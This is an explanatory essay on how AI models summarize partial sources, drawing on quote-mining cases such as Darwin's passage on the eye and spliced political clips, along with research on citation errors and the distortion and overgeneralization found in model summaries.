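# How AI models should summarize excerpts and fragments of a source

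## What a fragment is and how a model comes to summarize one

AI models often summarize texts when they have only part of them. A user pastes one paragraph of a report, a search engine returns two lines of a web page, or a program supplies the first pages of a long file. The part the model receives is a *fragment*, and the complete document, speech or recording is the *full source*. An accurate summary of a fragment can still mislead readers about the full source, because the missing text may qualify or reverse the fragment's apparent meaning.

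A familiar fragment is Charles Darwin's remark in *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* that to suppose natural selection had formed the eye, with all its devices for focusing and for adjusting to light, "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest degree". In the rest of the paragraph, Darwin recalls that common sense also rejected the idea of a moving earth at first, and then reasons through the difficulty. Animals' eyes range from simple to complex, and each grade is useful to its owner. Eyes vary, and offspring inherit the variations. If such variations help an animal when its conditions of life change, natural selection can build a complex eye by small steps, and the difficulty of believing this, however hard for the imagination to overcome, "should not be considered as subversive of the theory".

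That wording is from the sixth edition, of 1872. In the first edition, of 1859, the idea seems absurd "in the highest possible degree", and the next word is "Yet", so someone copying from it would have needed only one more word to catch the turn in the argument. Darwin added the sentence about the earth in 1861, which moved the reply proper a full sentence later, and dropped "possible" in 1866. Darwin Online reproduces the first edition and records the changes between editions.

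Suppose a model receives only the first sentence and writes, "Darwin concedes that it seems absurd to think natural selection could have produced the eye." That summary is true and fully supported by the text the model received. But a reader who sees nothing else will probably conclude that Darwin thought the eye a serious, perhaps fatal, problem for the theory, and Darwin rejects that conclusion in the rest of the paragraph. People have drawn it in print. TalkOrigins' *Claim CA113.1* (2001), an entry in an archive of replies to creationist arguments, traces the claim that Darwin acknowledged evolution's inadequacy to Scott Huse's 1996 book *The Collapse of Evolution*. The entry also notes that Darwin spends three more pages on plausible intermediate eyes, with living animals as examples.

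Darwin's way of arguing makes such accidents likely. In the last chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (reproduced by Friends of Darwin), he writes that he tried to give the objections to his theory "their full force". Any author who does this leaves sentences in the book that, read alone, seem to support the other side. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Contextomies* collects many other accurate quotations that mislead out of context. This can happen without bad faith, since a page break after the word "degree" would mislead an honest reader or a program in the same way.

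### What a model receives, and what a summary is for

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on such models. Each time the model answers, it works from a single input, which contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the user's request, and any documents or search results the surrounding software has added. It cannot read the rest of a source unless that software gives it a tool for doing so. Apart from the input, it has only what it learned in training. That may be enough for Darwin's paragraph, since copies of the book are all over the internet and a model may well recognize the sentence, but it doesn't help with last week's board minutes.

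The input has a maximum size. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself, and likens it to "working memory". The guide gives the window of models such as Claude Fable 5 as one million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 750,000 words of English, far longer than *The Origin of Species*.

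So a shortage of space no longer explains most fragments. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the input grows, an effect known as "context rot", and longer inputs also cost more to process. Developers therefore usually send only what seems relevant. Some chat applications also drop the oldest text when a long conversation fills the context window ("first in, first out"), and that text may include the document under discussion.

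Retrieval-augmented generation automates this selection. Software splits documents into chunks and stores them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the chunks that best match it and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from those. This lets the model use private or recent documents that were not in its training data, but it also means the model answers questions about documents it has never received in full.

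A summary is a shorter text that someone can use in place of a longer one. Readers expect it to give the main points in roughly their original proportions and to add nothing. They also assume it describes the whole source. Someone who asks what a report concludes wants to know about the report rather than the four paragraphs that a search step happened to select. A model that has only a fragment can meet these expectations only for that fragment, and the reader often can't tell that the summary covers just part of the source.

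### How fragments arrive

In the simplest case, a user pastes in an excerpt. Either the user chose where the passage begins and ends, or someone else did and the user is passing it on. The difference matters because a user with the full report open can check the next paragraph, while someone who found the passage in a social media post may not know that the text continues.

Transcripts of clips are similar but lose more. Someone cuts forty seconds out of an hour-long speech, and software turns the audio into text. The cut often leaves out the question the speaker was answering. The transcript also loses the tone of voice, so a sarcastic remark reads as sincere.

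Google's *Control your snippets in search results* explains that Google creates search snippets automatically from page content and designs them to show whatever best relates to the particular search, so two searches can produce different snippets of the same page. Site owners can limit their length or block them altogether. Google may also use a short description that the site's owner has written for the page instead of text from its body.

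The free preview of a paywalled article is usually its opening paragraphs. The publisher picks the stopping point to sell subscriptions, and news articles tend to put the striking claim first and the qualifications, or the reply from the person accused, further down.

Retrieved chunks share a weakness with search snippets: both are selected for their resemblance to the question. The question "Did Darwin think the eye was a problem for evolution?" resembles his sentence saying that the eye's evolution seems absurd at least as closely as the long conditional argument he answers it with. Retrieval therefore tends to favor passages that state the point in the question's own terms, whether or not the author went on to endorse them.

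Finally, a model may get a fragment from a tool when it works as an AI agent, carrying out a task step by step and calling on other software as it goes. Many of these tools return only part of what they read. The file reader in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, returns at most the first 100 lines unless the agent asks for more, according to LangChain's *READ_FILE_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*. Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the manual for the tools in its coding agent Claude Code, describes a reader that takes PDFs of more than ten pages in ranges of at most twenty pages. An agent that calls this reader only once on a forty-page report gets at most half of it.

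Claude Code's web tool removes more of the source. It trims large pages to a fixed number of characters, then gives the remaining text and a question to a small, fast model. In most cases, the main model receives only the small model's answer. Anthropic calls this "lossy by design" and cautions that when the answer is that a page does not mention something, this "may only mean the prompt didn't ask about it". Agent software commonly cuts long text in some way. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of how agents use tool output, cites systems that truncate long output, mask it, compress it, or save it to a file for the agent to open.

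Agents can often request the missing part of a source, but they may not do so. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined session logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers and code hosts. Responses often exceeded the size limit; 28% of the calls that fetched proposed code changes ran over 8,000 tokens. Every service offered a way to request the next part, but no agent in the logs ever used it. After a cut-off response, the agents went on to their next step. The finding comes from one deployment, the study's two outside datasets do not test it, and the agents were writing software, not summaries. Still, the absence of any such requests suggests that agents given a fragment will often work from only that fragment, even when one request would return the full source.

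### Three states of knowledge

What a model can reasonably say about a fragment depends on what its input reveals about the cut.

Sometimes the user tells the model that the text is a fragment, for example by writing "here is the first half", or the software adds a notice. When a file is too long for Claude Code's reader, the tool returns the first page under the words "PARTIAL view", with a note on how much of the file it covers and how to read more. Web pages can have such notices too. One online edition of Darwin has "This is page 172 of 505" beneath the passage on the eye.

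In other cases the model has to infer from cues that text is missing, such as a list that begins at item 4 or a paragraph that refers to a table that is not there. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a case where the tester capped a fetched page at 5,000 tokens. The text broke off in the middle of a web address, before the tutorial itself had begun, and Claude reported this. How the text reached the model can also be a cue, since a model that knows it is reading a search snippet needs no further sign that the page is longer.

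This kind of inference can be wrong. In another test by the same project, the text stopped at 20,696 characters although the tester had set no limit. Claude detected that material was missing and attributed the gap to page scripts that the tool does not run. Agent Ecosystem Testing found that the causes were the scripts and a built-in length limit, which Claude missed. Claude also misjudged how much text it had received. It estimated one page at 13,700 characters in one run and 14,200 in another, while a script that measured the same fetch counted 25,925. When the software supplies an exact figure, that figure deserves more trust than the model's estimate.

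Sometimes nothing in the input shows that anything is missing. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons*, which covers six AI tools, reports that the code editor Cursor appears to filter the web pages it fetches and present the result as complete, so its agents do not report a cut. A clean edit to a transcript can also leave no sign that text was removed.

Darwin's sentence could fit any of these descriptions, depending on what comes with it. If it comes with a page number and the chapter title, "Difficulties of the Theory", the model can identify it as a small piece of a book and tell roughly where it belongs. If the sentence comes alone, the phrase "seems, I freely confess" still suggests that Darwin is about to answer an objection. A paraphrase such as "Darwin called the idea absurd" leaves out even that clue.

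A model can report a cut only if the input contains a notice or a cue, and what it should say is a question only in those cases. Adding "there may be more to this text" to every summary would not help, because readers could not tell which summaries it mattered for. When a cut leaves no trace, the people who build the software are the ones who can fix this, by adding a notice.

### Scope labels and distortion warnings

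A model might give a *scope label*, which is a neutral statement of what it saw and did not see. For Darwin, it could read, "This summary covers one sentence from chapter VI, not the rest of the chapter." The model might go further and give a *distortion warning*, which is a statement that the missing text may change what the fragment seems to mean. For example, it could write, "Darwin appears to be setting out an objection here, and the text that follows may answer it."

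A model can write the label using only facts about the input, but to write the warning it has to make a judgment about text it has not read. If that judgment is wrong and the author meant exactly what the passage seems to mean, the warning casts doubt on an honest quotation. A label alone can be too weak, though. A reader who learns that a summary covers a single sentence of Darwin's still has no reason to suspect that the sentence is half of an argument, and may come to believe what Huse's readers were invited to believe.

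A model summarizing a fragment therefore has to decide whether to say anything about the text being a fragment and, if so, whether to give a label, a warning or both, and how to word them. A student who pastes in Darwin's sentence and asks for it in plainer English already knows it is one sentence and gains little from being told. But if the student asks what Darwin thought about the eye, leaving this out could badly mislead them.

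## How accurate quotations mislead

Darwin's sentence about the eye is misleading when quoted alone because he answers it later in the paragraph. Excerpts can leave out other things too, and some of these omissions are much harder to detect from the excerpt alone.

Researchers often call quoting out of context *contextomy*. The journalist Milton Mayer coined the word to describe how Julius Streicher, editor of the Nazi weekly *Der Stürmer*, habitually truncated passages from the Talmud so that they seemed to recommend greed and murder. Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, distinguish contextomy from misquotation, which changes the wording, and from the straw man, which restates an opponent's position in a form that is easier to attack. Words quoted out of context are usually accurate, but they make the speaker appear committed to a position he or she never took. A rough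 test for a summary is therefore whether the speaker would accept being held to it.

Every quotation is cut from something longer, so cutting is not a fault in itself. When President Lyndon Johnson signed a health research bill in 1965, he quoted Thomas Jefferson's view that "the care of human life and happiness" is the only legitimate object of good government. Jefferson had been talking about keeping the peace, and Johnson left out his next words, "and not their destruction". Walton and Macagno think Johnson distorted the remark but hesitate to call this a fallacy. Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. It matters little to someone asking what Jefferson thought government was for, but a good deal to someone asking whether he favored public spending on medicine.

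### What a cut can remove

Dropping even a short qualifier can make a quotation misleading. In 1985 the journalist Sidney Blumenthal wrote, "On the right, Fossedal is widely regarded as his generation's most promising journalist." Four years later, an advertisement for Gregory Fossedal's book quoted Blumenthal as saying that many considered Fossedal the most promising journalist of his generation. The advertiser also reworded the sentence, but it was misleading because it left out "on the right", and nothing in the advertisement suggests that the words are missing.

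A qualifier can also be a whole sentence, so a fragment that leaves it out can still look complete. The British Homeopathic Association reported to a House of Commons inquiry one paper's conclusion that there was some evidence that homeopathic treatments worked better than placebo. According to the paper's next sentence, that evidence was weak because the trials were poor, and the better trials were more likely to find no benefit.

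Sometimes the author goes on to reverse the quoted statement. John Adams is often quoted as saying that a world without religion would be "the best of all possible worlds". In the full passage, which Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* reproduces, Adams says he was only tempted to exclaim this while reading. He then calls the exclamation fanatical and says that without religion the world would be hell.

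An accurate quotation can mislead when the speaker was reporting someone else's view. During the 1996 US election campaign, a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore as saying that "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Walton and Macagno recount that Gore had said those words in a 1992 television interview, but he was describing tobacco company scientists who "will claim with a straight face" that this was so. He then said that smoking does cause lung cancer. CNN made the same kind of error in 2008, when an interviewer told the Republican Sarah Palin that *National Review* could not tell whether she was incompetent, stupid, unqualified or corrupt. The magazine had been describing the impression that press coverage gave of her.

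An accurate quotation can easily mislead when the speaker is explaining how an opponent thinks. PolitiFact examined a TikTok video of a speech at Stanford University in which Barack Obama described how to destroy people's trust by flooding them with dirt and conspiracy theories. The clip made Obama seem to recommend this tactic. In the full speech he was warning about it, and a few sentences later he named Vladimir Putin as someone who had learned the lesson.

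An answer can change its meaning when it is quoted without the question. In March 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, American media quoted the French president, Jacques Chirac, as saying that "regardless of the circumstances, France will vote 'no'". According to Walton and Macagno, the discussion had been about how France would vote that evening, so the "circumstances" were things like the votes of other Security Council members. Chirac's sentence continued with a reason, that France saw "this evening" no grounds for going to war to disarm Iraq. He also said that France did not refuse war on principle. Quoted alone, the remark sounds like a permanent refusal, though a reader might suspect that context is missing because the quotation doesn't say which circumstances he meant.

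A quotation can reproduce every word and still lose the speaker's *tone*. In April 1989 Claudine Schneider, a member of Congress, told a Republican gathering that Vice President Dan Quayle had returned from Latin America wishing he had studied Latin harder so he could talk to the people there. She then admitted that the story was a joke. Several publications reported it as true, and it became a standard example of Quayle's supposed ignorance. A transcript that ended just before her admission would have misled readers in the same way.

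Finally, a fragment can lose *what a pronoun refers to*. Thomas Huxley, who coined the word "agnosticism", wrote that it is wrong to claim certainty without evidence that justifies it, and then said of this principle that "it is all that is essential to Agnosticism". Someone in an online discussion group cut the principle but kept the sentence about it, so the next statement in the quotation, about what agnostics reject, seemed to be the essential part. The philosophical difference is subtle, and Walton and Macagno admit that the case is not easy to analyze. But "it" and "this" are common in ordinary prose, and when a fragment begins in mid-argument, it is often easy to attach them to the wrong thing.

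### Splicing

An editor who splices a recording joins separate passages, so the audience hears a sequence the speaker never said. After an ordinary cut, someone with the full source can usually recover the meaning by reading a little further in either direction. A splice hides the missing material in the middle of the excerpt, and the false meaning comes from joining the passages on either side.

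A spliced clip of Obama has circulated for more than twelve years. Full Fact's *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama’s views on democratic ideals* (October 2026) rates as false the claim that it shows him calling ordinary men and women "too small-minded to govern their own affairs". The words come from a speech he gave to young Europeans in Brussels on March 26, 2014, according to *Video Claims To Show Barack Obama Saying Individuals Should ‘Surrender Their Rights’* (Atienza, 2020). Obama said that an older view of power threatened democratic ideals, and that "this alternative vision argues that" ordinary people are too small-minded to rule themselves and must surrender their rights to "an all-powerful sovereign".

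PolitiFact explains that the clip's maker removed that attribution by jumping from one passage of the speech to another during a shot that cuts away from Obama. The 19-second clip, which Snopes transcribed, opens with the end of an unrelated sentence, about "the international order that we have worked for generations to build", and goes straight to the line about ordinary men and women. The edit replaced the people whose view Obama was describing with an international order that he supported.

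The transcript still shows signs of the edit. Its opening words are not a complete sentence. Later, the clause "that order and progress can only come" when people surrender their rights has no verb to introduce it, because the editor cut "argues". A careful reader could notice both gaps, but listeners probably don't, since spoken grammar is often loose.

Corrections have not stopped the clip. Piaker (2014) pointed out on FactCheck.org, within months of its appearance, that Obama was describing an ideology he explicitly rejects. The clip was back in 2020, when Atienza checked it, and again in June 2025, according to Myth Detector's *Did Barack Obama Say That Ordinary People Are Incapable of Managing Their Own Affairs?*

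In October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election, the BBC documentary series *Panorama* spliced Donald Trump's speech of January 6, 2021, the day his supporters attacked the Capitol, in a way that worked against him. The program ran his announcement that he would walk to the Capitol with the crowd straight into the words "we fight like hell", though he had spoken the two passages more than fifty minutes apart. In the speech, the announcement led into a remark about cheering on senators and members of Congress, and soon afterwards Trump spoke of people making their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically".

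The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned in November 2025 after a newspaper published a leaked memo criticizing the edit. The BBC apologized and accepted that the edit had given the mistaken impression that Trump had directly called for violent action, but it refused to pay compensation. Trump sued for defamation in December.

In the full text, Obama plainly rejects the view he describes. Trump did say "fight like hell," and even with the full transcript, people still disagree about what his speech as a whole encouraged. The edit of the speech was misleading whichever side is right, because it showed viewers a statement that Trump did not make in that form. A model with evidence of a splice can therefore warn about it without first deciding what the whole speech meant.

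A quotation can mislead when a writer uses an ellipsis to join separate parts of a source. In 2008 a press report quoted Obama as telling congressional Democrats, "This is the moment", and then, after an ellipsis, "I have become a symbol" of America returning to its best traditions. Obama's campaign replied that in the full remark he had said the enthusiasm of the crowds "is not about me at all". An ellipsis shows that words are missing, but not how many. A model could accidentally do the same thing if it received several chunks of one document and quoted them as a continuous passage.

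### Whether the full quotation repairs the impression

Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher, studied contextomy in two 2005 papers, one in *Media, Culture & Society* and a companion on its consequences in the *Journal of Communication*. He concluded that a false impression can linger even after people see the quotation in its original context. Restoring the missing words still helps readers form an accurate view.

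Research on retractions is less consistent. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues note in *Did he or didn't he?* that retracted misinformation often continues to affect how people reason about events, but the evidence on impressions of a person is mixed. In one earlier experiment, allegations of misconduct continued to harm people's impressions of fictional political candidates after the researchers refuted them. In another, retracting an accusation of immoral behavior against a fictional person outside politics fully removed its effect. These results may not apply to quotations taken out of context, because retracting a claim means saying it was false, while restoring context changes what an accurate quotation means. They still make it risky to give a misleading summary and rely on correcting it later.

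### How often citations misstate their sources

Collections of misleading quotations cannot show how common the problem is, because their compilers leave out quotations that don't mislead. Research on scholarly citations does report error rates. In this field, a "quotation" is any citation offered in support of a statement, whether or not it repeats the source's words, and a "quotation error" is a citation whose source does not support the statement.

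*Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas, combined 46 studies that had checked 32,074 quotations in medical publications. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong. About 8% of all quotations had major errors, meaning that they did not agree at all with what the original authors had claimed, and about another 8% had minor errors. The rates had not improved over the past decade. Results varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular journal or field.

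Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, showed each of 2,648 authors a real paragraph citing one of that author's articles and asked whether the citation was appropriate. In all, 16.6% said no, which Wakeling and colleagues treat as the error rate. This is very close to the medical figure, but partly by chance, because "inappropriate" and "unsupported" are different standards.

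The authors' other answers show how much depends on the definition:

| Authors' judgment of the citation | Share |
|---|---|
| It oversimplifies the article | 24.2% |
| It is not an appropriate citation | 16.6% |
| It generalizes inappropriately | 15.3% |
| It is misleading for the reader | 12.7% |
| The article is unrelated to the statement | 6.5% |
| The article contradicts the statement | 1.6% |

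Among authors who thought a citation oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called it appropriate. However, only about 2% of the 127,928 people invited took part, apparently because spam filters blocked many of the invitations, and authors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

Some of the complaints describe the same losses as the political examples. One author's article reported that certain immune cells clear debris in young settings, but the citation left out that restriction. Another found a strong correlation, which the citing paper presented as causation. Authors approved of 83.2% of the citations that related to a central element of their work, but only 38.7% of those about a background element. A passage chosen because it matches a search query may well come from the background, which is a reason to take care with retrieved chunks, although the survey did not study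 them.

Few respondents suspected malice, and many thought that the citing authors were mostly doing their best. Some blamed the habit of citing from an abstract, a keyword or another paper's reference list. Authors who cite this way are working from a fragment, and they can badly misrepresent the source. Wakeling and colleagues describe an earlier study of a commentary that criticized a scale for judging the quality of medical studies. Of the indirect quotations of the commentary, 98% presented it as supporting the scale's use. The earlier study's researchers concluded that the great majority of those who cited the commentary had not read it.

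Quote mining differs from citation error because the quoter picks the passage for the false impression it gives. A citation error can arise from haste, a bad memory or a wrong number in a reference list, and many have nothing to do with where someone cut a text. The 16.6% and 16.9% figures therefore do not estimate the chance that a given fragment misleads. To estimate that, researchers would have to sample the kinds of fragments that models receive, compare each with its full source, and count how often the main conclusion changed. The answer would surely differ between a viral political clip and a paragraph that a student copied from a textbook. The citation studies do show that a model summarizing a scholarly article should not assume that the article describes its sources correctly.

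### Checking a quotation against the full article

Quotations are easier to check in news headlines, because the article often contains the original words. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to compare headline quotations with the article text in Korean news. In one example, a financial expert said that the country might end up like Greece if it did not keep its public finances healthy. The quotation in the headline omitted this condition, stating that a Greek-style debt crisis was on the horizon.

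Song and colleagues drew articles at random and left out those where the headline quotation appeared word for word in the body. Trained annotators judged that 814 of the remaining 1,600 headline quotations, about half, had changed the speaker's meaning and that the other 786 had changed only the wording. That share is far above the citation error rates, but it applies only to altered quotations in one country's news up to 2019.

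The program turns each quotation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In training, it learned to give similar numbers to a headline quotation and its best match in the article's body, and different numbers to other quotations, including ones from the same article. A small classifier then predicted whether the headline had distorted the quotation. It reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 would mean it caught every distorted quotation with no false alarms. A standard language model of the time, trained for the same task, scored 0.754, so the special method improved the score only slightly.

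The program compared each headline with only one quotation from the body, so it often wrongly flagged headlines that fairly combined two. For example, a headline about prison-like conditions and poor food drew on separate remarks by the same speaker. Current models can read the entire article at once, so they can check a headline against several quotations together.

A more basic problem is that Song and colleagues excluded word-for-word quotations, reasoning that simple text matching can find them in the body. Text matching would also find Gore's sentence about smoking in his interview transcript, and the quotation would count as accurate. A checker has to read the surrounding sentences to catch that kind of distortion, and a model with only the fragment doesn't have them.

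## Being faithful to the excerpt and being faithful to the source

A checker that has only the fragment can test whether a summary matches it, but not whether the summary fairly represents the whole source. Let S be the full source, F the fragment the model received, and Y the summary it wrote.

Y is *faithful to the fragment* if F supports every claim in Y. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, trained annotators to use a test from earlier research. A source s supports a claim c if it is truthful to say, "According to s, c." The checker applies this test to each claim in Y, with F as s.

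Y is *faithful to the source* if a reasonable reader who takes Y as an account of S ends up with no belief about S that reading S would overturn. This standard covers what the reader concludes as well as what Y states, so Y can fail it without containing a false sentence. Every summary leaves things out, and an omission counts against Y only if it is material, meaning that it would change a reasonable reader's main conclusion.

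A summary can be faithful to the excerpt F without being faithful to the source S, even though F is part of S. In a mathematical proof, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more. But in ordinary writing, an author can withdraw, limit or answer an earlier sentence, so the rest of S can undermine a conclusion about S that F alone gives good grounds for.

### The board minutes

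Suppose the minutes of a charity's board meeting run to eleven items. Under item 3, the treasurer reports a deficit of £40,000. Under item 4, the board approves the sale of the charity's hall, subject to a valuation. Under item 9, the treasurer reads out the valuation, which is far lower than anyone expected, and the board withdraws its approval and puts the sale off until June. Someone pastes items 1 to 5 into a chat and asks a model what happened at the meeting. Here are four sentences it might write:

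| Summary (Y) | Faithful to the fragment (F)? | Faithful to the source (S)? |
|---|---|---|
| The treasurer reported a deficit of £40,000. | Yes | Yes |
| The board approved the sale of the hall, subject to a valuation. | Yes | No |
| The board put off the sale of the hall until June. | No | Yes |
| The board approved the sale of the hall to a developer. | No | No |

The sentence about the approval accurately records item 4, but it misleads because readers will think the approval still stands. The model cannot tell from items 1 to 5 that this sentence is riskier than the one about the deficit, and a metric that compares a summary only with its input would give both sentences full marks.

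A model could write the sentence about June if an earlier email in the same conversation mentioned the delay, but it should name the email so that the reader can check it. Its training may also have covered the rest of a famous text such as Darwin's. But if the model guessed, it was right by luck, and guessing will also produce sentences like the one about the developer. Being faithful to the source is therefore not a reason to go beyond the evidence. The model can instead limit what readers conclude from the part it has.

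### Copying the source's words

Copying item 4 word for word would still leave the reader believing that the sale was going ahead. Research on *extractive* summaries, which consist entirely of sentences or phrases copied from the source, shows how often copied text misleads readers like this. An extractive summary is itself a fragment, although the program that chose it had the full text.

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 extractive summaries that 16 systems had produced from 100 English news articles. Two annotators compared each summary with its article, and 30.3% of the summaries had at least one problem. Many of these problems were more confusing than misleading. In 15.4% of summaries, a pronoun or a phrase such as "that's why" had nothing clear to refer to, and in 10.7% a sentence or phrase lacked context it needed, such as the statement that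 a "but" contrasted with.

Less often, the copied words took on a false meaning. One article described an Indian army team's plan to clear trash from Mount Everest and mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died attempting the peak. A system put "More than 200 climbers have died" next to "to clean up the trash", as if the climbers had died collecting litter. Such wrong connections appeared in 1.1% of summaries, and wrong references in 3.9%. Another 4.9% misled readers in some other way, even though the article supported what they stated. One of these could lead readers to think that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

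The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article. That works well for news, which usually puts the main point first, but it would work badly for the board minutes.

Those systems predate today's chat models. Worledge and colleagues later had GPT-4, a 2023 model, answer questions mostly in exact quotations from web pages. They examined 1,383 citations and found only 3 that didn't support the claim. In all three, the model had taken the quotation out of context.

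One question was about the status of the right to property under India's constitution. The model answered with the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". On the web page, this was one of two statements in a multiple-choice question, and students had to decide which were correct. The statement is true, but the page did not present it as fact. A model that quotes this way could just as easily have picked a false statement.

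Three failures in 1,383 is a very low rate. The true rate may be a little higher, since each citation led to a snippet of about 1,000 characters and the annotators could have missed a reversal elsewhere on the page. Quotations are also easier to check than paraphrases, because the reader only has to judge whether the context changes the meaning, not whether the rewording is fair. Annotators took over 40% longer to check paraphrased answers than quoted ones.

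Consumer products have done much worse with quotations. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini.

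Often the assistant had not copied at all. Perplexity quoted a statement about Turkey as ending "EU membership criteria remain unmet", but the original ended by saying the criteria "are not up for negotiation". ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker. These answers are unfaithful even to the text the assistant cited, so quotation marks do not show that a model has been faithful to the excerpt.

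### Changing the subject of the sentence

A model can also write about the excerpt instead of the events it records. Item 9 undermines the sentence "The board decided to sell the hall," because that sentence is about the meeting. Nothing in the other six items can make "In this extract, the board decides to sell the hall" false, because it is only about items 1 to 5. The present tense helps, because writers commonly use it to describe what is in a text and use the past tense for events.

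A true sentence about an extract can still suggest that the extract is typical of the source. If someone asks what the board decided about the hall and the model replies only that in this extract the board decides to sell it, most people will conclude that the sale is going ahead. They will assume the model would have mentioned any reason to doubt it.

For that reader the objection is sound, and the sentence is not faithful to the source. The objection is much weaker for a user like the student who only wanted Darwin's sentence in plainer English. If it applied to every reader, nobody could describe one chapter of a book without misrepresenting the book. Still, the phrase "in this extract", like any scope label, does not indicate that a later item might reverse the decision.

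The EBU study describes a ChatGPT answer that misled readers by leaving out how few events a figure covered. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. That is about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. Both of ChatGPT's numbers came from the source, but it left out the 29 and wrongly described all 219 events as analyzed.

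Journalists found significant problems with missing context in 14% of all answers. Copilot, which gave the shortest answers, had the highest rate, at 23%. In one case it drew on an article about a radio debate but reported only one of the two opposing views. In the BBC's own evaluations, the rate fell from 22% in December 2024 to 13% about six months later. The EBU's toolkit for developers lists context as one of four things a good news answer needs, along with accuracy, sourcing and a clear distinction between opinion and fact.

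Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that whether readers can recover the missing context matters more than how much a summary removes. They want AI tools for searching scientific literature to report both. A model could do this if it had the full source. If it has only a fragment, it can point out that there is more to read, but it cannot describe the missing text.

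### How models strengthen what they read

Models' summaries also tend to make stronger claims than their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for changes from a finding about particular people to a claim about a whole category, from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. For example, researchers in one trial reported that a procedure for severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. In DeepSeek's summary, this became "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

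The three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The 73% figure comes from LLaMA, which included a broad conclusion in 93 of its summaries of 100 medical abstracts, when only 20 of the abstracts contained one.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 4.85 times as many of the models' summaries had a broad conclusion.

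Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models were an exception, with summaries that did not differ significantly from the originals.

These figures are not error rates in the ordinary sense, because a change from "was" to "is" could count as overgeneralizing, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Still, someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants to know what its authors concluded, and they may have had good reasons to be cautious.

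Models may do this partly because they find broad claims too convincing. *Generics in science communication* found that language models rated such claims higher than both laypeople and scientists did.

News assistants have similar trouble expressing doubt. In the EBU study, they refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. When asked about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, Gemini said the US Geological Survey had estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000. One broadcaster pointed out that the agency's model had given a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. The answers date from May and June 2025, so newer assistants may do better.

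Some newer results are better. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer, and neither distorted anything in 75 question instances. But both left out information, so even a model that adds no errors can fail the second standard.

### When the source is already incomplete

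Strengthening a claim does more harm when the model has only a fragment. In the board minutes, "subject to a valuation" is the only clue in items 1 to 5 that the sale might not happen. A model that shortens item 4 to "The board is selling the hall" removes that clue and leaves the reader no reason to ask what happened next. Also, if a fragment contains half of the source's caveats and the model drops half of those, the reader gets only a quarter of them.

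Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied both losses in newer models. Their study covers long reports based on many sources, so it does not replicate Peters and Chin-Yee's. They used a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, to compare each report's main conclusions with evidence from the documents the report cited. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions materially stronger than the evidence ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The judge may be too strict, since a human annotator agreed with it on only 62% of the flagged claims in a sample.

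The agents had read very little of what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages and otherwise relied mostly on search snippets, typically about 585 characters long. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write the reports again, giving them the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially too strong:

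| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

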